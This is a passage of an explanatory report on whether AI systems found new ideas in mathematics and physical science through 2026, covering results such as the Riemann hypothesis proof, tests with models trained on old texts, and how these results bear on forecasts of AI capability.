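### Zeros of the zeta function

Anthropic's August 2026 result more plausibly involved a new idea. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. An unreleased version of Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%.

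According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the team asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself, but Claude soon gave up and chose the related question. It tried 650 ideas that failed, and coordinated about 60 copies of itself to examine different approaches. The people involved did little more than encourage it. So Claude itself found a problem it could make progress on, which is a small part of what Wolf thinks obedient students can't do.

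James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result "seems to provide". This is a stronger statement about novelty than most of the remarks on the unit distance proof, and it comes from a leading expert who had no part in the project. But it was an early reaction, and he said only "seems", so someone may still recognise the idea from elsewhere. Maynard also praised Anthropic for crediting earlier work, but he saw no way for the approach to reach the Riemann hypothesis.

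### The Riemann hypothesis

About three months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis by a different route. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

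The main evidence about who did what is Alpöge's statement (2026). He had prepared for the problem since his student days. By his account, he saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a matching situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he says he has little mastery of some of the later mathematics.

One precursor of the proof is an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A simple case shows the principle. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. If every solution of some equation is a root of that polynomial repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions. The repetition, called multiplicity, lowers the bound from 1,000 to 100. Mathematicians normally check for it by taking derivatives, which whole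 numbers don't have.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are a standard way to carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. Claude proposed using about √*X* lifts for a weighted count of primes up to *X*, or 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge says this was one of dozens of Claude's suggestions that left him in awe.

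Claude and Alpöge also drew on very recent work published by a rival AI company. The timeline summarised in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins on October 6 with an OpenAI announcement, which Alpöge connected to Stepanov's method, and ends six weeks later, on November 16.

This account has obvious limits, since Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". Independent mathematicians have so far said more about the proof's correctness and importance than about its ideas. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's famously surprising move. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively,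 and a shorter version would make it much easier to see which earlier ideas the proof relies on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that people could previously ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The proof answers that doubt, because many people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test.

### Other results of 2026

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, lists the open problems that such papers claim to have dealt with, and the list overlaps substantially with Bloom's collection. The survey treats these as claims and not as a definitive count of problems that AI has solved. Some of the most prominent results from the second half of the year are:

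| Date | Result | What is known about the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| July | Alpöge presents a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | He said he found it using Claude Fable 5 |
| August | OpenAI announces ten results, including solutions to several Erdős problems | Each has a Lean certificate, which establishes correctness but not origin |
| September | GPT-6 Astra disproves Erdős Problem 1, which dates from 1931 | It used linear algebra, and Bloom found a more natural version using lattices |
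| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were pursuing a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started |
| November | Buckmaster and Alpöge announce a stronger Navier–Stokes result | It followed their earlier work on the same problem |

The Navier–Stokes case led to a dispute over credit. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster described his progress, and his dealings with OpenAI, only hours before the company's announcement. Lean made the proof comparatively easy to check, but nobody has a similar tool for working out where the ideas came from. OpenAI verified its 166-page paper in Lean in 17 hours, a job that *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates would have taken people 132,800 hours.

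### Recall, recombination or something new?

The evidence supports a rough sorting:

| Category | Results |
|---|---|
| Already on record, so recall or rediscovery | Erdős Problems 333 and 397, and 9 of DeepMind's 13 answers |
| Recombination, with a good deal of reasoning | Erdős Problem 728 and the unit distance counterexample |
| Candidates for conceptual novelty | The zeta-zeros result and the Riemann proof |

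Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in January, but the problem was minor and known methods were enough to solve it. The unit distance counterexample is far more impressive, and someone who counts its change of perspective as a new concept could move it down a row. It fits better under recombination because the experts could name a source for nearly every part.

Problem 1196 is harder to classify, because its solution did more than apply a known method but didn't clearly introduce a new concept. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, and Price solved it with ChatGPT in spring 2026. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that earlier attempts had begun by translating the problem into probability theory. ChatGPT worked on the problem in its original terms, and its solution implicitly linked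 whole numbers and probability in a way that surprised specialists. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this new strategy to a chess opening that people had overlooked out of convention.

The two candidates in the last row could also move to a higher row. The Riemann proof builds on Stepanov's argument and uses theta lifts. Both were already known, so the proof's novelty depends on whether using one in place of the other counts as a new concept or as a very distant combination. None of these results shows a model posing a question that changes what mathematicians study. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

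### Is a proof that nobody understands an advance?

Some critics think the source of the ideas matters less than whether anyone can understand them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows a proof can believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, while someone who learns only that a computer accepted 17 million lines has to trust the computer. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) similarly distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, meaning how well it serves the various purposes mathematicians use proofs for.

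The usual reply is that truth and understanding are each valuable, and a proof can supply one without the other. Goldreich's *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* distinguishes a proof's power to convince people that a claim is valid from its power to explain why. He cares most about the explanation, but his distinction also implies that an unreadable proof has some value. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis holds, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is off by less than √*x* · log *x* / (8π) for every *x* ≥ 2,657. Mathematicians can now use that bound without assuming the hypothesis, whether or not they understand why it is true.

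The objection is right that understanding is a goal in itself. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, says that mathematicians ultimately want understanding more than a supply of true statements. But the objection applies to some of AI's proofs more than others. The simplified unit distance argument takes only a few pages, and a graduate student with the right background can follow it. When people can't understand a proof, they can also look for another that explains more, and Emily Riehl, speaking on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, expects that they would.

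A correct proof is enough to show a forecaster that AI can settle a hard question, but experts have to understand the proof before they can tell where its ideas came from. They have started that work on the Riemann proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about it.

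## Has AI found anything new about the physical world?

Mathematicians can check a proof without looking at the world, but a physical theory can be free of contradictions, fit every experiment so far and still be wrong. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026; the Russian version of a New York Times article) reports that Marcela Carena, who directs Canada's Perimeter Institute, thinks choosing between such theories requires testing them against nature. AI's success in mathematics may therefore not carry over to fields that depend on experiments.

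It does seem to carry over to the mathematical part of physics. In 2026 Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in India, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind collected 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for an expert. They gave the problems to agents from five companies, and OpenAI's Astra ended up with 49 right. Some of its answers at first disagreed with the experts', but when the experts rechecked, they kept finding small mistakes in their own calculations. Rechecking only the disagreements can't lower a score, so 49 may be slightly too high. Astra is unlikely to have remembered the answers, because nobody had published them.

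Physicists have also used models this way in research. In February 2026, OpenAI and several physicists published a formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. The work on gravitons mentioned earlier grew out of that work. Anthropic (2026) commented that people had identified the problem and that their main finding would have been interesting even without the model's simplified formula.

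In all these cases the theory already existed, and the model worked out what it implied. Finding a new theory is a different task, and several people have tried to test whether a model can do it.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would consider a model that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he thinks today's systems clearly couldn't do it.

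By 1911, however, a good part of the theory was already in print. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry in 1908. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces and the calculus that goes with it. A model's training data would therefore include the jump that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. The model would still have to do Einstein's next four years of work, but Zahavy concedes that a machine could plausibly have done much of that. A test of the jump itself would need training data that stops in 1906.

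David Benrimoh, David Harel and colleagues proposed a more detailed version in May 2026, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. Developers give a testing team the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the system hasn't seen, and assembles what people knew before it.
3. The testers direct the system to the problem that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at the answer.
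4. The system can ask for experiments. The experts supply a result if scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it, and otherwise refuse.
5. The system passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The fourth step improves on Hassabis's version because the system has to work out which measurements are worth making. The third step is hard to do fairly because anyone who knows the outcome will be tempted to mention the important clues and leave out the distractions. On Gowers's account of difficulty, even a few bits of information can save an enormous amount of searching.

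A system could fail either version of the test and still be an excellent scientist. Thousands of physicists had access to the literature of 1911, but only Einstein found general relativity. David Hilbert came close in 1915, but only after hearing Einstein lecture on it.

### Models that have read only old texts

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a current model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts.

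Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum theory and relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article about these projects, describes how he prompted it with physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy. Bluer light, which has a higher frequency, gives each electron more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate units, called light quanta, whose size depends on the light's frequency.

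Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This sounds close to Einstein's idea, but the model didn't add that a pulse's energy depends on the light's colour. Without that, the idea doesn't explain why blue light gives electrons more energy. The idea may not have been new either. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a great many independent pulses in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. A model trained on the physics of the 1890s could easily have picked up the phrase from him.

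Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which leads almost directly to the equivalence principle. The model still usually failed, and mostly imitated the style of old physics books.

The best-known model of this kind is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. One of several tests in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

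They also tested whether models trained on such text could learn Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 tries at each problem. They solved some, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, though a model might also make that change by luck in 100 tries.

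### What can a small model's failure show?

Hla's model and talkie are both weak by current standards. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the paper's own model, TypewriterLM, and with two ordinary models on multiple-choice school science questions. Guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
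|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so nobody should have expected it to discover quantum theory. Its poor score is only partly due to questions that are unfair to a model whose training text stops in 1900. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text. The modern model did better on average, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. They attribute the rest to badly scanned text and the subjects that old books cover.

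A failure like Hla's should barely change anyone's mind about what a much larger model could do. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a much larger model, trained on the same kind of text, could find quantum theory. Suppose also that a model as small as Hla's would fail 99% of the time even if the larger one could succeed, and would always fail if the larger one couldn't. After seeing the small model fail, this person should lower the estimate from 50% to 49.7%.

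A bigger model trained on old text would be a better test, but there may not be enough of it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Very little of the old text is about physics. Papers from the Royal Society account for 70 million, or 0.13%, of the 54 billion tokens that Luo and colleagues collected. Both teams also used mostly English text, while Einstein and Minkowski wrote in German.

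Post-training is also a problem, since developers usually use modern examples or modern models to teach a model to answer questions. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building the answers in their training examples almost entirely from words in the historical passages. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems might also avoid it, because the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on the date, but developers would have to keep later physics out of the problems.

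The opposite worry is that leaks of later material into the training data could produce a false success. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal, although its data should have stopped before he took office. Later material can get in through, for example, library stamps and editors' notes on old documents, or documents with the wrong date. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of working out a theory and a 5% chance of having read it in a misdated document. If it then produces the theory, the odds are about five to one that the theory came from the document. The researchers would need to search the training data for the theory before believing the result.

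### Predicting orbits without gravity

Another way to test theory-making is to give a model plenty of clean data about a simple world and see whether it finds the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits in the early 1600s, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a single law of gravity:

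*F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²*

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law.

They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where each planet would go next using only the planets' positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R²* above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the model's predictions.

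The answers did not follow Newton's law. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, three of which didn't contain the distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)). These formulas look absurd partly because the program has to return a formula even when the answers follow no simple law. But when the researchers gave a comparison model the true positions, speeds and masses, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

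The model failed to find the law even when Vafa and colleagues tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion reveals the masses. This addresses a possible objection to the test on planets orbiting a much heavier sun. The force depends on the masses, but the model could not have learned them from the positions, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a better explanation for the failure. The original model received positions as labels rather than numbers. Each axis was divided into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and at the start of training the model had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. It learned only a rough map of space, so it couldn't work out distances or divide by their squares, as Newton's law of gravity requires.

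Liu and colleagues gave a model the actual coordinates and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. The model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they also limited how far back it could look. Over a short time step, a planet's motion approximately follows this rule:

*next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²*

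When Liu and colleagues gave a model only the last two positions of an orbiting body, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but with only two positions it has to calculate the acceleration, which comes from gravity.

So the original failure doesn't show that this kind of model can't learn a physical law. But the researchers chose the restriction because they knew that in Newton's physics the next moment depends only on the present state, so they had supplied part of the idea themselves. Someone studying an unknown phenomenon wouldn't know which restriction to impose, though a program could try many.

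The experiment also involved small models trained only on coordinates. A large language model has been trained on Newton's work and can write a program that searches for formulas. Such programs have existed for years. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes one, AI Feynman, that recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for earlier software. It worked from clean data, and people had already chosen the variables. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), more recent AI work in physics has mostly moved towards accurate predictions that nobody can turn into a law.

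According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, regards an AI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture as real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions. But he thinks the disproof still combined ideas from the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap.

### A hypothesis about stolen tails

In February 2025 Google presented an AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks the hypotheses. Google's most widely reported example of its use came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London, who had spent years on a puzzle in bacterial genetics and had not yet published the answer.

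The puzzle was how the same small packages of DNA get into very different species of bacteria. Each package makes its own protein shell, but to enter a new cell it needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A given tail usually fits only certain bacteria. The team's experiments had shown that the shells can leave a cell without a tail and pick up tails from various phages outside it. The co-scientist received a short description of the question and, two days later, ranked essentially this explanation first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it didn't.

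*New Scientist* soon pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these packages spread by stealing phage tails, and that the system had access to it. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published, but said that they were in different places and the system had put them together. The 2023 paper did not include the idea that packages could take tails outside the cell. The researchers had assumed that a package could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and this had held them up. The co-scientist may have rejected that assumption, or may simply not have taken it into account.

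This makes the hypothesis a recombination, much like Swanson's idea about fish oil. It's better evidence than a typical test on old results, such as the experiments on missing mass, where the answers were already in a database, because the final answer here was unpublished. But the test overstates the system's usefulness in one respect, because the people who wrote the question already knew that it had a good answer and which background was relevant. Scientists with an open problem know neither. A better sign of the system's usefulness is that Penadés found one of its other suggestions new and plausible enough to start testing.

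The co-scientist's work on liver scarring led to a similar disagreement. Two of the three types of drug it suggested reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue, but a biologist outside the project objected that the drugs were already known for this effect. The experiments confirmed that the suggestions were good, but not how much of the credit belonged to earlier papers.

### Designing proteins

It is easier to show that a protein is new, because anyone can compare its sequence with those in databases. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it can attach to. Many drugs work by binding to a particular target in the body, so biologists want to design proteins that bind to targets they choose.

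Researchers have mostly used specialised models to make discoveries about the physical world. Djajadikerta describes one such model, ESM3, which learned from protein sequences and structures and designed a fluorescent protein very different from any found in nature. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could also design proteins, by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

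At that rate a laboratory has to make about nine designs to get one that binds, which is practical when it can test many at once. Specialised tools have done at least as well. RFdiffusion, a design program from 2023, succeeded 19% of the time on its own five targets, and the success rate of BindCraft, a later program, ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since some targets are much harder than others and laboratories use different thresholds for binding.

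Specialised models also supplied some of the sequences and helped choose which candidates to test, so the 11% is the result of the whole system, not of the GPT-6 models alone. Measuring how much GPT-6's reasoning added would require a comparison with and without GPT-6 on the same targets. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug, which must reach its target, do something useful there and be safe.

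### Scores on tests of discovery

Most science tests consist of isolated questions, and a model can do well on those without being able to run a research project. Song and colleagues tried to measure the difference in late 2025. They divided real projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics into typical tasks and wrote 1,125 questions about those tasks.

The averages were lower than on ordinary science tests, and scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.85 at planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a standard laboratory measurement. A chemist needs both skills, so a project can stall if either is weak.

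Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high barely changed its scores, which went from 0.70 to 0.69 in biology and from 0.58 to 0.60 in physics. The best models from four companies also tended to fail on the same questions, sometimes with the same wrong answer, so taking a vote among several models wouldn't help much with the hardest questions.

Song and colleagues then gave models whole projects, in which a model proposed a hypothesis, got results from a simulation or experiment, and revised the hypothesis. Models did well on some projects even though they had scored poorly on the individual tasks involved. This can happen because a model working on a project can see the result of a bad guess and try again, whereas only its first answer counts on an individual task.

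These scores are a year old, and Astra's 49 out of 50 on Raju and Netrapalli's problems suggests that at least the scores in theoretical physics would now be much higher. But each of those problems has a definite answer that an expert can calculate in a day. They don't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, or what it does when an experiment gives a confusing result.

### Missing ideas and missing experiments

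When AI fails to find something new about the world, it may lack an idea or a measurement. One way to tell which is to supply the measurement and see whether the AI then succeeds.

By this standard, the orbital model lacked an idea, or at least a helpful restriction. It had perfect data on 10 million solar systems, and more of the same would probably not have helped. Hla's model failed even with the puzzling observations in its prompts, but it was probably too weak to use them, so its failure is little evidence about ideas in general. GPT-5 was given the measurement in the question, so its trouble with NMR spectra was a lack of skill.

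The co-scientist and the protein design systems, by contrast, produced plenty of ideas, and the difficulty was finding out which were right. In a more extreme case, Google DeepMind's GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals in 2023, far more than chemists could make and test. Djajadikerta points out that most of them came from swapping one element for another in a known type of structure, so GNoME also stayed close to existing ideas.

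Sometimes the two problems are hard to separate. Djajadikerta's example is William Farr, who found that cholera in London in 1849 killed far more people on low ground than on high ground. Farr blamed bad air collecting in low places, but these districts were close to the polluted Thames. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted outbreaks but could never have found the waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded it.

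This is right about the microbe, which biologists needed microscopes to find. But the physician John Snow argued in 1849 that cholera spread through water, without having seen any microbe. During the epidemic of 1854 he went from door to door asking which company supplied each house with water. He counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied from a polluted stretch of the river, and 37 per 10,000 houses supplied from further upstream. He knew which measurement to make because he already had the idea. An AI that could suggest Snow's survey would have been more useful than one that predicted Farr's figures perfectly, but someone would still have had to carry out the survey.

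In other cases, the available measurements don't settle which theory is better. In 1905, Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether and Einstein's special relativity explained the known experiments about equally well. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's because it was simpler and led to more new physics. A system that scored theories only by how well they fitted the data would have had no basis for choosing between them.

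General relativity needed both an idea and new measurements. In 1911, with only part of the theory, Einstein calculated that the sun would bend starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. An expedition set out to measure this during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia detained the astronomers. By the end of 1915, Einstein had the full theory, which roughly doubled the prediction to about 1.7 seconds, and astronomers confirmed it during an eclipse in 1919. A machine that had found the final equations in 1911 could have checked them immediately against existing measurements of Mercury's orbit, but it would have had to wait for an eclipse to test the bending of light.

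## How should the distinction change forecasts of AI capability?

A forecaster who thinks AI models mostly recall what people have written can build that belief into a forecast in two ways. They can apply a discount, counting only part of each gain in test scores as real ability. Or they can set a ceiling, claiming that some results will stay out of reach however much developers train models of this kind. People often argue for a ceiling with evidence that supports only a discount.

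### A discount and a ceiling

Suppose one model scores 60% on a test and its successor scores 80%, but 5 of the 20 extra points come from questions that leaked into the training data. The real gain is 15 points, so the right discount on the measured gain is a quarter. Discounts of about this size are easy to defend: Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept only about four-fifths of its score when researchers altered the tasks.

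When an ability grows exponentially, though, even a harsh discount only postpones the forecast:

*delay = doubling time × log₂(discount factor)*

If the length of the tasks a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, and a sceptic thinks the true length is a tenth of the measured one, the sceptic's forecast is later by 3.32 doublings, or about 12 months. The growth rate stays the same unless recall accounts for a growing share of the results. Claiming a ceiling changes the forecast from "a year later" to "not with models like these", so that claim needs evidence that progress on some kind of problem stops.

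### METR's task-length trend

The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many forecasters extrapolate its measure of task length, the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead.
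2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has this form:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^s)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the time horizon, and *s* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 40 hours and *s* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

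| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | About a work week |

The last row and the 3.6-month doubling time come from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and they fit the earlier trend well. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days over the whole record. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours, horizons would reach about 35 hours a year later at the faster rate and about 18 hours at the slower one.

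The individual numbers are much less certain than the trend. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Capabilities were also getting harder to measure during the period covered by its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added longer tasks, so the last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others.

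Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but it doesn't affect the rise from 2 hours to a week.

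For the argument about recall, the choice of tasks matters more. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and reinforcement learning and repeated attempts work best on tasks like these. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A sceptic could reasonably forecast slower progress on work like this, but lower scores in one round of tests are not evidence of a limit on what models can achieve.

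### Forecasts that models would find nothing new

*My model of what is going on with LLMs*, by the computer scientist Cole Wyeth (February 2025), makes one of the clearest sceptical forecasts. Wyeth wrote that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science, despite knowing more than any person. He also answered no when the researcher Abram Demski asked whether models had produced any novel insights. He concluded that they lacked some mental functions and guessed that supplying these would take decades.

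This was nearly right as a description of early 2025. FunSearch had already improved on a known mathematical construction, and Demski had heard second-hand of a chemist who fixed a failed synthesis with a model's suggestion and couldn't find the idea anywhere online. But even in May 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the unit distance disproof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far" (quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*).

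Wyeth's forecast failed. A commenter had asked him how he would react if a model became the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics by the following winter. He replied that a correct and reasonably interesting result "would completely change my mind". The unit distance disproof easily met that standard, a few months after the date the commenter had proposed.

By then Wyeth had already changed his mind for another reason. He had bet Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, that time horizons would level off before 8 hours. He conceded after the result for Opus 4.6 and wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. His forecast is easy to score because he named two things that would count against it, and both happened.

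In October 2025 another sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, partly because language models handled novelty badly and had discovered nothing useful. Nobody can score that forecast until 2032, but the sceptic also made claims that can be tested sooner. The sceptic said models wouldn't improve rapidly at agentic tasks, in which they act for themselves over many steps, and would fail if asked for a new theoretical insight or given an unfamiliar video game. A year later, time horizons had grown more than tenfold, models had settled open conjectures, and GPT-6 Astra had done fairly well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

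These failures should raise the sceptic's estimate, but perhaps not to a high number. If the events of 2026 were 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2032 as in one where it doesn't, an estimate of 0.1% should rise to about 2%. The sceptic also had other reasons for doubt, such as how much data models need to learn something, and proofs in mathematics don't address those.

RAND's June 2025 commentary has a mixed record. It correctly picked pure mathematics as the most likely place for early discoveries, because computers can check proofs. It also doubted that AI would deliver an indisputable breakthrough any time soon, and in mathematics that was wrong within a year. Its main prediction was years of argument over whether AI's findings were novel and useful. That has held up well in the natural sciences, as in the dispute over the co-scientist's hypothesis about stolen phage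 tails.

Another forecast from October 2025, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, treated whether language models could "solve math" as mostly independent of their general progress. It was useful to separate the two before the results came in, but anyone who accepts that separation can't then take the Riemann proof as strong evidence that AI will soon transform biology.

### Forecasts that extrapolated too far

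People who expected fast progress have also made mistakes, by overestimating it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the middle of that year. GPT-5, released in August, scored about 75%. *tdko's Shortform* compared the scenario with the results at the time and found that the length of tasks AI could complete was also below the forecast.

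The forecasters behind the scenario then moved their dates later, and in early 2026 moved them closer again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could take over coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes similar swings among experts generally and argues that AI improved steadily throughout.

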